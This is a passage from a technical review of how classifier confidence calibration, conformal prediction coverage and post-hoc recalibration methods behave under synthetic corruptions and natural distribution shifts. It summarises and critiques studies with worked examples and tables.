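Accuracy and the quality of the probabilities worsened at the higher drift strength, and keyboard typos did the most damage. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their probabilities did not consistently degrade less. Minderer and colleagues found that bigger image models were also better calibrated under drift, so this benefit may not extend to text models.

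Temperature scaling did better here than in the image studies. Temperatures fitted on the original French texts still worked on the altered ones. Combining temperature scaling with a step that first tried to restore the original wording gave the best Brier score and negative log-likelihood. But two levels of everyday writing variation are probably a milder test than full cloud cover, and a correction that works on them may still fail on badly garbled text.

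Typos can also lower accuracy without a detectable change in calibration. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), language models judged whether one sentence follows from another. With typos in 20% of the characters, a model with 0.8 billion parameters lost ten points of accuracy and changed 17% of its answers. Its ECE rose by 0.030, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.09, so the true effect could be zero. Larger models changed between 5% and 8% of their answers.

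The same study tested typos on a dataset designed to detect models that rely on matching words. Typos raised ECE by 0.069 in one setting but appeared to lower it slightly in another, because misspelled words no longer matched and the model could not use this faulty shortcut. The shortcut caused more miscalibration on clean text than the typos added.

*Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, rather than whether confidence is calibrated. It used arithmetic word problems and LLaDA, a language model that fills in its text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On clean problems, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 66.6% of comparisons, where 50% would be chance. Real human misspellings that left the numbers in the problems intact reduced this to 63.3%, while accuracy stayed at 76.5%. Artificial character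 swaps, which could also scramble the numbers, reduced the share of comparisons to 57.5% and accuracy to 37%. The swaps did far more harm mainly because they destroyed information needed to solve the problems, so the kind of typo matters as much as the number of typos.

### Why the direction of the clean error matters

In all the image tests where these studies report the direction of the change, confidence rose relative to accuracy as inputs drifted. The studies differ on the size of this change and what determines it. Because confidence usually rises relative to accuracy, a model's initial calibration error largely determines whether drift will at first improve or worsen its calibration, and what effect a correction fitted on clean data will have later.

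Take a model that is underconfident by u on clean data, and suppose that drift at some level adds r to the difference between confidence and accuracy. Without correction, the size of the error is |r − u|. If temperature scaling removes the clean error and the push stays the same, the error is r. Scaling therefore helps only when

r < |r − u|, which means r < u/2

In the earlier table, the underconfident model has u = 9. Correcting it reduces the error on clean data and at level 1, where r is 3, but increases the error from level 2 onwards. For a model that is overconfident by o on clean data, the error is r + o without correction and r with it, so scaling reduces the error by o at every level.

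The results for individual encoders in the satellite study follow this rule surprisingly well. The table shows how much temperature scaling changed ECE under cloud:

| Encoder | Clean ECE | Change at level 1 | Change at level 3 | Change at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi | 0.062 | −0.065 | −0.066 | −0.057 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.064 | −0.011 | +0.069 | +0.083 |
| DOFA-Base | 0.039 | −0.017 | +0.043 | +0.058 |
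| ResNet-18 | 0.039 | +0.032 | +0.044 | +0.047 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.048 | −0.005 | +0.003 | +0.001 |

Prithvi and Swin-Tiny had almost the same clean ECE but responded in opposite ways to temperature scaling. It lowered Prithvi's ECE by about 0.06 at every level, as expected for an overconfident model. It lowered Swin-Tiny's ECE slightly at level 1, then raised it at higher levels by about as much as its clean ECE, as expected for an underconfident model. Underconfidence would also explain why Swin-Tiny had the worst ECE of the 16 encoders on clean images and the best under cloud. The near-zero effect of temperature scaling on the group averages therefore combines large gains for some encoders with large losses for others.

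ConvNeXt-L doesn't fit either pattern. These figures are averages over four datasets, and the model may have been overconfident on some and underconfident on others. Temperature scaling also changes high and low confidences by different amounts, so the rule can only be approximate.

The rule may also explain the French result. If those language models were overconfident on the original texts, as such models usually are, then lowering their confidence should help at both strengths. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* reports a result that is harder to explain. Temperature scaling improved ECE under mild damage but worsened it in severe low light, a reversal the rule predicts only for models that start out underconfident. The study attributes this to the models' nearly constant confidence, which rescaling could not make more informative. That explains why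 scaling couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't fully explain the rise in ECE, because even a constant confidence can have an ECE of zero.

The signed gap between confidence and accuracy on clean data is easy to measure and helps an operator choose a correction. Overconfidence on clean data is worth removing because drift will probably add to it. For an underconfident model, the choice depends on how often its inputs will be damaged, because no single temperature suits every level of drift. Whether leaving the underconfidence in place helps depends on the amount of drift, and the model's confidence will be too low while inputs stay clean.

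## Recalibrating a model for the whole range of drift

No single temperature suits every level of drift, as the results for the satellite encoders show. Researchers have tried either fitting the correction on damaged images as well as clean ones or letting it vary from one input to the next.

### Why one temperature fails

Take a classifier with two classes whose logits always differ by 3. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.95. Suppose that it is right 95% of the time on clean images and 70% of the time under drift, and that the margin between the logits stays at 3. The temperature that makes confidence equal to an accuracy a is

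T = 3 / ln(a / (1 − a))

The fitted temperature is about 1.0 for clean images and 3.5 for drifted ones. Fitting a single temperature on equal numbers of both gives about 1.9, at which average confidence equals the average accuracy of 0.825.

| Temperature | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy, clean | Confidence minus accuracy, drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.95 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 1.93 | 0.825 | −0.125 | +0.125 |
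| 3.54 | 0.70 | −0.25 | 0 |

The compromise is wrong by 0.125 at both ends. Its level-averaged ECE is therefore 0.125, but its pooled ECE is 0.

A more flexible formula wouldn't help in this example. Both kinds of image arrive with a confidence of 0.95, and any function of confidence alone has to treat them alike. In most real networks the margin shrinks somewhat as images get worse. If it fell to 2 under drift, confidence would be 0.88, and a function that leaves 0.95 alone and turns 0.88 into 0.70 would be right in both conditions. Temperature scaling can't do this, since the temperature that suits the clean images leaves the drifted ones at 0.88. (The flexible function has a cost too: a clean image that happens to get a confidence of 0.88 will also be marked down to 0.70.)

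### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression is a post-hoc method with this kind of flexibility. It fits a staircase that may rise or stay level as confidence increases but may never fall. Suppose a practitioner sorts 500 held-out predictions into five groups of 100:

| Confidence | Right | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 56 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 0.53 |
| 0.85 | 64 | 0.64 |
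| 0.95 | 90 | 0.90 |

The model was less accurate at confidence 0.75 than at 0.65, which would make the staircase go down. The method therefore merges the two groups and assigns both their combined accuracy, 106 out of 200, or 0.53. A new prediction with confidence 0.85 is recalibrated to 0.64. The real algorithm starts from single predictions instead of ready-made groups and determines the steps itself.

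With more than two classes, the usual version treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. This can change which class has the highest probability, and so may affect accuracy. A variant preserves accuracy by keeping the classes in their original order of probability.

### Fitting the correction on noisy images

Tomani and colleagues kept the existing calibration methods but fitted them on noisy held-out images, putting together the ten accuracy-matched noise levels described earlier.

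They tested this on 11 models, four trained on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet. For each model they fitted five methods twice, once on clean held-out images and once on noisy ones. The methods were temperature scaling; an ensemble version that blends the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and a uniform distribution; isotonic regression; an accuracy-preserving variant of isotonic regression; and temperature scaling followed by isotonic regression. They tested on perturbation types absent from the fitting data: geometric changes for CIFAR-10 and other image corruptions for ImageNet. The noisy fit also did better for all five methods on ObjectNet, which contains real photographs of objects from unusual angles and on unusual backgrounds.

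The table shows pooled ECE, averaged over perturbation types.

| Model | Uncalibrated | Temperature, clean fit | Temperature, noisy fit | Isotonic, clean fit | Isotonic, noisy fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet50 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet121 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR-10 MobileNetV2 | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.165 | 0.079 |
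| ImageNet ResNet50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet ResNet152 | 0.129 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.135 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| ImageNet DenseNet169 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.133 | 0.045 |
| ImageNet EfficientNetB7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.049 |
| ImageNet Xception | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
| ImageNet MobileNetV2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.181 | 0.046 |

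The best result for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 was 0.044, from the accuracy-preserving variant of isotonic regression. Isotonic regression gained the most from the noisy fit. Its average over the 11 models fell from 0.152 to 0.060, while temperature scaling's fell from 0.106 to 0.074. When fitted on clean images, isotonic regression was worse than no correction for seven of the 11 models.

#### Where the noisy fit made things worse

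Tomani and colleagues describe the improvement as holding for every architecture, but their own figures contain four exceptions among the 55 pairs of model and method, all on ImageNet:

| Model | Method | Uncalibrated | Clean fit | Noisy fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Temperature scaling | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| VGG19 | Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.057 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| Xception | Accuracy-preserving isotonic regression | 0.205 | 0.076 | 0.101 |
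| ResNet50 | Temperature scaling | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 |

The ResNet50 difference is negligible, but for VGG19 the noisy fit doubled the error of temperature scaling and left the model worse calibrated than it was without correction. This is likely because the noise lowers accuracy all the way to chance, while many ImageNet corruptions are much milder, so the fitted temperature was too high. For MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, the noisy fit was better than the clean fit for all five methods, but only isotonic regression improved on the uncorrected model.

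#### The cost on clean data

The ImageNet results by severity level show the same compromise as the two-class example. With temperature scaling, the noisy fit left ECE on clean images about as high as in the uncalibrated model, and ECE fell as drift grew. The same happened with the ensemble version and with temperature scaling followed by isotonic regression. Isotonic regression alone was about as well calibrated on clean images as the standard methods fitted on clean data, and it also had low ECE under heavy drift. The accuracy-preserving variant was slightly less well calibrated on clean images.

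The results at each drift level matter more here than the averages, because a correction fitted on ten pooled levels can get a low pooled ECE just by matching the overall accuracy.

*Supplementary Material for Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* recommends isotonic regression, with or without prior temperature scaling, for practitioners who care most about clean data and have plenty of held-out images. The suggestion to add temperature scaling is hard to reconcile with the clean-data results just described. With few held-out images, isotonic regression also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, by at most about one percentage point.

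A larger drawback is that, after the noisy fit, isotonic regression had a worse negative log-likelihood than the uncalibrated model in ten of 11 cases, although its Brier score was better in all 11. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the negative log-likelihood rose from 2.81 to 2.93. The lowest step of the staircase is often zero, which probably explains the rise. The accuracy-preserving variant mostly avoided this increase and is safer for anyone who uses the whole list of probabilities.

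#### Noise or named corruptions?

Realistic damage to the held-out images might seem better than plain noise. Tomani and colleagues tried this with VGG19 on CIFAR-10, using the four extra ImageNet-C types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation).

| Method | Clean fit | Four named corruptions | Gaussian noise at ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.158 | 0.102 | 0.053 |
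| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.152 | 0.096 | 0.057 |
| Temperature scaling, then isotonic | 0.173 | 0.112 | 0.051 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.176 | 0.127 | 0.049 |
| Accuracy-preserving isotonic | 0.167 | 0.114 | 0.044 |

Fitting on the named corruptions reduced the error, and fitting on noise instead roughly halved what remained. Tomani and colleagues conclude that their noisy images represent drift in general, but the experiment doesn't establish this because the two fitting sets also differ in strength. The noisy set covers every accuracy down to chance, as the geometric tests do, while the four corruptions at their standard levels are probably milder on average. Noise may have worked better only because its strength matched that of the tests. Strengthening blur and spatter until they produce the same ten accuracies would settle the question, as would repeating the comparison on more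 than one network.

### A separate temperature for each image

If a correction used some sign besides confidence that an image is unusual, it could give clean images a temperature near 1 and drifted ones a temperature near 3.5. That sign would have to be available without labels.

#### Distance from the training data

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, criticise fitting on perturbed images for assuming what the drift will look like. Their density-aware calibration uses only clean held-out data and is based on the idea that a network's predictions are less trustworthy for images unlike those in its training data.

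For each new image, the method works as follows:

1. Record the network's internal response at several layers, such as the end of each block, and scale each response to length one.
2. At each layer l, measure the distance sₗ to the k-th closest training image. On CIFAR-10, k is 50.
3. Combine the distances into a temperature, T(x) = w₀ + Σₗ wₗsₗ, and divide the logits by it.

The practitioner chooses the weights that minimise the squared error of the probabilities on held-out data. The weights on the distances can't be negative, so a more distant image never gets higher confidence from the same logits. With a single layer, w₀ = 0.5 and w₁ = 2.5, an image at distance 0.2 gets a temperature of 1.0 and one at distance 1.2 gets 3.5. These are the two temperatures the earlier example needed.

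The method can learn about drift from clean data because some clean images are unusual too, and networks tend to make more mistakes on them. It fits a straight line to the fall in accuracy with distance among clean images, then extends that line to greater distances than it was fitted on. A graded benchmark is a good way to test whether the line still holds there.

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues applied the method before each of five existing post-hoc methods on 12 models, and computed level-averaged ECE over clean images and five severity levels of 18 corruption types. The table shows the results for ensemble temperature scaling on six of the models.

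| Model | Uncalibrated | Ensemble temperature scaling | With density-aware calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | 0.193 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-100 VGG16 | 0.344 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-100 DenseNet121 | 0.238 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| ImageNet DenseNet169 | 0.133 | 0.063 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet BiT-M | 0.117 | 0.066 | 0.040 |
| ImageNet vision transformer | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.033 |

Adding density-aware calibration lowered average ECE in 59 of the 60 combinations. The exception was a flexible neural-network method on CIFAR-100, where ECE rose from 0.110 to 0.150. For ensemble temperature scaling, the reduction ranged from 4% to 44%, with no obvious pattern in which models improved most. ECE on clean images hardly changed, so the method avoids the main drawback of a noisy fit.

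The fitted weights concentrated on a few layers, never the logits. This fits the two-class example, where the logits looked the same in both conditions, so any evidence of drift had to come from elsewhere. The method requires the operator to store the responses to many training images and search them for every prediction. For ImageNet, 1% of the training set was enough.

#### The size of the logits

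Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, need only the network's last layer. They use a quantity called the free energy:

F(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The negative energy, −F, is roughly equal to the largest logit. Softmax throws this information away, so logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the same confidence as logits of 13, 11 and 10. The negative energy is 3.2 for the first set and 13.2 for the second. On CIFAR-10, negative energy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it fell as corruption became more severe.

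To turn this into a temperature, Kim and Kwon fit one bell curve to the energies of right predictions and another to those of wrong ones. The temperature is then

T(x) = T₀ − θ₁·P_right(F(x)) + θ₂·P_wrong(F(x))

where T₀ is the ordinary temperature fitted on clean data, P_right and P_wrong are the heights of the two curves, and θ₁ and θ₂ are fitted numbers. Suppose right answers have a mean negative energy of 12 and wrong ones a mean of 8, both with a standard deviation of 2, and let T₀ = 1.5 and θ₁ = θ₂ = 5. An image at 12 gets a temperature of about 0.6, and one at 8 gets about 2.4.

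The formula can give the strangest images the correction meant for clean ones. An image with an energy of 2 lies far into the tails of both curves, so both heights are almost zero and the temperature returns to about 1.5. Kim and Kwon reduce this risk by adding pictures from outside the model's classes to the fitting data and counting every prediction on them as wrong, which should stretch the "wrong" curve towards unusual energies. They used 100 photographs of house numbers for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100 and 3,500 pictures of textures for ImageNet.

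They too averaged ECE over severities 0 to 5:

| Model | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Energy-based, no outside pictures | Energy-based, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet201 | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-100 VGG19 | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| ImageNet DenseNet201 | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| ImageNet ResNet18 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.053 |

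On ImageNet, the method did better than temperature scaling only when it used the outside images, and then only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the energy itself helped a good deal.

Kim and Kwon also report that their energy-based method alone matched or beat density-aware calibration combined with older methods. The ECE values were 0.050 and 0.051 on ImageNet-C, which is too close to call, and 0.060 and 0.085 on CIFAR-10-C. However, this comparison is inconsistent with their main results. Calibration with splines, one of the older methods, has an average ECE of 0.082 for VGG19 on CIFAR-100 in the main results but 0.280 here. Leaving out clean images can't explain a difference that large, so the two sets of results must come from different networks or different fits. Combining the energy-based method with density-aware calibration improved on the energy-based method alone for CIFAR-100-C but did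 worse on the other two datasets. Users would do well to compare the options on their own models.

### Prediction sets under drift

Some systems output a short list of possible classes instead of one answer with a confidence. Conformal prediction builds such lists so that they contain the correct class at a chosen rate, called the target coverage. Like temperature scaling, it is applied to a trained model and needs labelled held-out data.

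The simplest version scores each held-out example as 1 minus the probability of its correct class. With 99 examples and a coverage target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, every later prediction set contains all classes with a probability of at least 0.15. The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is miscalibrated, but only when new data come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, so the guarantee no longer applies under drift.

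Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, set thresholds on clean ImageNet photographs with a target of 90%, then tested them on ImageNet-C at levels 3 and 5. Some images got an empty set because even the most probable class fell below the threshold. The last column can be calculated from the other two because an empty set never contains the correct class.

| Corruption | Level | Coverage | Empty sets | Coverage among non-empty sets |
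|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 84.1% | 6.3% | 90% |
| Brightness | 5 | 74.6% | 10.3% | 83% |
| JPEG compression | 3 | 77.2% | 8.5% | 84% |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 52.2% | 18.4% | 64% |
| Contrast | 3 | 60.0% | 17.1% | 72% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5.3% | 75.7% | 22% |
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 50.9% | 20.1% | 64% |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 9.6% | 54.5% | 21% |

Averaged over all 15 types, coverage was 56% at level 3 and 28% at level 5. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) reports nearly the same decline with the same target, from 79% at level 1 to 59% at level 3 and 30% at level 5.

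Empty sets are easier to catch than non-empty sets that omit the correct label, because an empty set shows that confidence has dropped, and an operator can then send the image to a person. Under mild brightness changes, empty sets account for nearly all of the lost coverage. Under strong noise, almost four fifths of the non-empty sets also omit the correct label, and the user gets no warning from them.

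The failure also occurs outside ImageNet. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) set a coverage target of 80% and changed the appearance of images while adding noise. Coverage on CIFAR-10 fell from 76% at the weakest setting they list to 30% at the strongest, and on handwritten digits it fell from 72% to 24%.

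#### Restoring coverage makes the sets large

An operator who has unlabelled images from the new conditions can use them to adjust the thresholds. Correia and Louizos give more weight to clean held-out examples whose scores resemble those expected after the shift. They don't know the true scores without labels, so they bracket them between two extremes, one in which the model's probabilities carry no information about the correct class and one in which they are exactly right. The table compares the better version of their method with two alternatives, making no correction and fitting thresholds on labelled drifted images. Each cell gives coverage and the average number of classes in a set.

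| ImageNet-C level | No correction | Unlabelled correction | Labelled drifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7%, 2.7 | 94.8%, 29.4 | 89.8%, 10.7 |
| 3 | 58.7%, 3.3 | 93.5%, 123.3 | 89.9%, 80.1 |
| 5 | 29.8%, 3.3 | 84.0%, 265.5 | 89.7%, 338.6 |

The correction recovers most of the lost coverage, but at level 5 the sets contain about a quarter of the 1,000 classes. Even with labels, 90% coverage would require 339 classes per image. Such a list is too long to identify an object, but its length does show the operator that the prediction is extremely uncertain. The uncorrected sets contain about three classes at level 5, hardly more than at level 1, so their size doesn't reveal this uncertainty.

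Siahkali and colleagues first tried the simplest remedy, treating the model's own predictions on the new images as correct labels. This can't work well, because the resulting sets never contain more than one class (barring ties) and so can't have higher coverage than the model's accuracy. Their improved version replaces uncertain predictions with random labels, which raises the threshold. At the strongest noise, it raised coverage from 30% to 78% on CIFAR-10, where the average set contained 4.8 of the ten classes, but only from 24% to 53% on handwritten digits.

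### Learning the benchmark instead of drift

A correction fitted on perturbed images might apply to drift in general, or only to the benchmark's perturbations. The CIFAR-10 results are the best evidence that it applies generally, because some of the ImageNet test perturbations closely resemble the noise used to fit the correction.

A correction can also depend on the benchmark's mix of drift levels. In the two-class example, a temperature of 1.9 is the best single choice when half of the images are drifted. If a deployed camera delivers clean images 90% of the time, that temperature gives an error of 0.125 on every image. The uncorrected model has an error of 0.25 on only a tenth of the images, for an average of 0.025, so recalibrating for drift would make the average error five times as large. Anyone fitting a correction on perturbed images should therefore weight each level by how often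 they expect it to occur in deployment.

Density-aware and energy-based calibration can't memorise corruptions directly because neither fits its parameters on corrupted images. But both methods were judged mainly on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and researchers who keep whichever methods score well on the same few datasets can end up fitting those datasets indirectly. This can happen through small design decisions, such as which layers to measure or which outside images to add. Kim and Kwon tested one of these decisions by replacing the outside images of house numbers with images of textures. ECE on CIFAR-10 moved only from 0.0447 to 0.0451, so that choice, at least, had little effect on the result.

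A stricter evaluation would exclude a whole family of perturbations, such as all those that add fine-grained noise, from every stage of development. It would also choose how strongly to perturb the fitting data without reference to the test, and report ECE at each perturbation level, with results on clean inputs shown separately. None of the calibration studies described here does all of this.

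## Whether results on synthetic corruption hold for natural shifts

Even a strict evaluation of that kind would use photographs corrupted by software. An operator needs to know whether a model or correction that does well on these will also do well on real images from another camera, hospital or country. The few results on real photographs mentioned so far are mixed. Fitting corrections on noisy images also helped on ObjectNet, but corrections that improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 made it worse on ImageNet-A.

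The evidence so far gives little reason to rely on synthetic benchmarks to predict how methods will rank on natural shifts, or roughly how overconfident a model will become.

### The earlier dispute about accuracy

Researchers first asked this question about accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. The natural shifts were seven sets of unmodified images, including ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and frames from videos. The synthetic shifts included 38 image corruptions and several kinds of adversarial attack, which alter pixels to fool the model.

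A more accurate model tends to do better on every test set, so raw accuracies would make robustness seem to transfer when the model is simply better overall. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues took 78 ordinarily trained models and fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on clean ones. They then measured how far other models lay above the curve:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on clean images)

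Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy on clean images usually get 68% on the shifted ones. A specially trained model that also gets 80% on clean images but 71% on the shifted ones has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. The correlation between effective robustness to adversarial attacks and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was −0.05. Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and at best it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6% to 7.5%.

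Taori and colleagues cautioned that this result concerns an average over many corruptions, and that some single types, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted the natural results better than others. But models trained on those types had no substantial advantage on the newly collected datasets. Training on artificially altered images did help with one natural shift. A combination of two such methods raised effective robustness by 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

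#### A better choice of corruptions

The group that devised the overlapping score replied that the choice of corruptions was partly to blame. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruption types into six categories, grouping those with similar patterns of overlap. Five of the categories correspond roughly to geometric changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. The group then built thousands of random benchmarks from these types and compared 21 models' accuracy losses on each benchmark with the same models' losses on five natural test sets.

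Variety and balance both helped. With six corruption types, the average correlation was 0.67 if they came from two categories and 0.72 if they came from all six. Making a 12-type benchmark very unbalanced lowered its correlation from 0.74 to 0.68. The best design used three types from each category, 18 in all:

| Natural test set | Correlation with ImageNet-C | Correlation with balanced sets of 18 |
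|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ObjectNet | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The balanced sets were clearly better for drawings and other renditions but worse for ImageNet-V2, a result Laugros and colleagues could not explain. With only 21 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9, so the gain in the average is suggestive at most.

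Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2, while Taori and colleagues found 0.24 for their average over corruptions. The difference is probably mainly because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting what a model's clean accuracy predicts. They state that the models' clean accuracies were comparable, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large network trained on extra data, so some of the high correlation probably reflects general skill. Such a correlation can still help someone predict which of several models will lose the least accuracy, but it is much weaker evidence that a technique for resisting corruption will also resist natural shift.

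### Confidence when the loss of accuracy is equal

A model's accuracy could fall by the same amount under corruption and under natural shift while its confidence behaved quite differently. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested this in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* by training networks to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes, then testing them on other subtypes. For example, a network might learn "dog" from one group of breeds and be tested on different breeds. The new photographs are real and uncorrupted, and the broad label is still correct.

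For comparison, they applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at all five levels to images of the familiar subtypes. For each type, they interpolated between severity levels to find the point where accuracy had fallen as much as it did on the new subtypes. They then compared the falls in average confidence for a ResNet-50, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Accuracy lost (approximate) | Confidence lost under corruption | Confidence lost on new subtypes |
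|---|---|---|---|
| 25 broad ImageNet categories | 30 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living-17 (animals) | 32 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Nonliving-26 (objects) | 39 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist (25 orders of species) | 13 | 8.3 | 3.8 |

On the first dataset, corruption added about 12 points of overconfidence and new subtypes added about 20. A corruption benchmark that matched the accuracy loss from new subtypes would therefore have understated the added overconfidence by two fifths. Blur and noise remove some of the evidence for every class, which tends to bring the logits closer together. A sharp picture of an unfamiliar animal still contains plenty of detail, some of which may be strong evidence for the wrong class.

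The iNaturalist comparison uses only three corruption types, because most of the others lower accuracy by more than 13 points even at level 1. ImageNet-C's lack of milder severity levels is a problem here too.

Temperature scaling fitted on the familiar subtypes reduced the ResNet-50's ECE on the new ones in all four datasets, though the reduction varied widely. ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.178 on the ImageNet categories and from 0.193 to 0.083 on iNaturalist. Vector scaling, a more flexible method that adjusts each class separately, did worse than temperature scaling on the new subtypes in three of the four datasets.

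These networks were trained from scratch. When Su and colleagues used a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, confidence fell by 14.5 points on the new subtypes instead of 11.2, and the difference between the two kinds of shift became small. Corruption tests may therefore be a better guide for pretrained models, although this result comes from one network on one dataset. More varied training data also reduced the gap between ECE on new and familiar subtypes, from 0.31 with one training subtype to 0.23 with four, with the number of images per category fixed.

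### Recalibration on eight real shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues carried out the broadest test of whether calibration methods work outside synthetic benchmarks. They used eight tasks in which the test images really do come from somewhere else:

| Task | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Living17, 17 kinds of animal | some subtypes | other subtypes |
| Entity30, 30 broad categories | some subtypes | other subtypes |
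| iWildCam, 182 classes of wildlife | some locations | other locations, with different species frequencies |
| EMBED, breast density | one mammography machine | five other machines, and another image type from the first |
| Chest X-rays, healthy or not | one collection | another, with different scanners, patients and disease frequency |
| Diabetic eye disease, five grades | images from the US | images from India and France |
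| CameLyon, tumour in tissue slides | three hospitals | two hospitals with different staining |
| DomainNet, 345 kinds of object | photographs | clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches |

They compared five ways of training: ordinary cross-entropy (the negative log-likelihood), label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and label smoothing with entropy regularisation. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class to slightly below 1 (0.953 with their setting and 17 classes). Entropy regularisation rewards the network for spreading probability across classes, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already gets right.

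Roschewitz and colleagues trained 240 models from scratch, one for each combination of six network designs, five training methods and eight tasks. They built another 180 from large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2, adding a biomedical pretrained model for the four medical tasks. They then applied ten post-hoc calibration methods, including temperature scaling, isotonic regression and energy-based calibration, to all 420 models.

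#### A few pictures of textures

Energy-based calibration had performed best on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, but Roschewitz and colleagues suspected that its advantage might come from the outside images in its fitting data. They gave the simpler methods outside images too, adding texture photographs equal to about 10% of the held-out data. Because the textures have no correct class, they set the target for each of the K classes to 1/K.

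Under real shift, temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as energy-based calibration, and it was the most consistent method across the eight tasks. When every method used the textures, the differences between them were not statistically significant. The energy-based formula, which had seemed to matter on synthetic corruptions, brought no reliable benefit.

The earlier two-class model, whose logits always differ by 3, shows how textures can help. Temperature scaling on clean data leaves its confidence at 0.95, which matches its accuracy there. Now add one texture for every ten images, with a target of 0.5. The best confidence becomes

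(0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 1.1 = 0.91

which requires a temperature of 1.3. If the shift lowers accuracy to 70%, overconfidence is now 21 points instead of 25, but the model is underconfident by four points on clean images.

This is still a single temperature, so it lowers the model's confidence on every input, shifted or not. That would explain why textures helped on mammograms and X-rays even though they look nothing like those images. It would also explain the trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues saw on five of the eight tasks, where methods with lower ECE under shift tended to have higher ECE on clean data. An operator who expects mostly clean images may be better off without the textures.

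#### Density-aware calibration

Density-aware calibration almost always helped on synthetic corruptions, but its effect on the real shifts was mixed. It helped substantially on mammograms from new machines, made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays, and worsened calibration on the tissue slides when combined with either of two other methods.

The type of shift doesn't fully explain how well the method performs. A new mammography machine and a new stain both produce covariate shift, yet the method did well on one and badly on the other.

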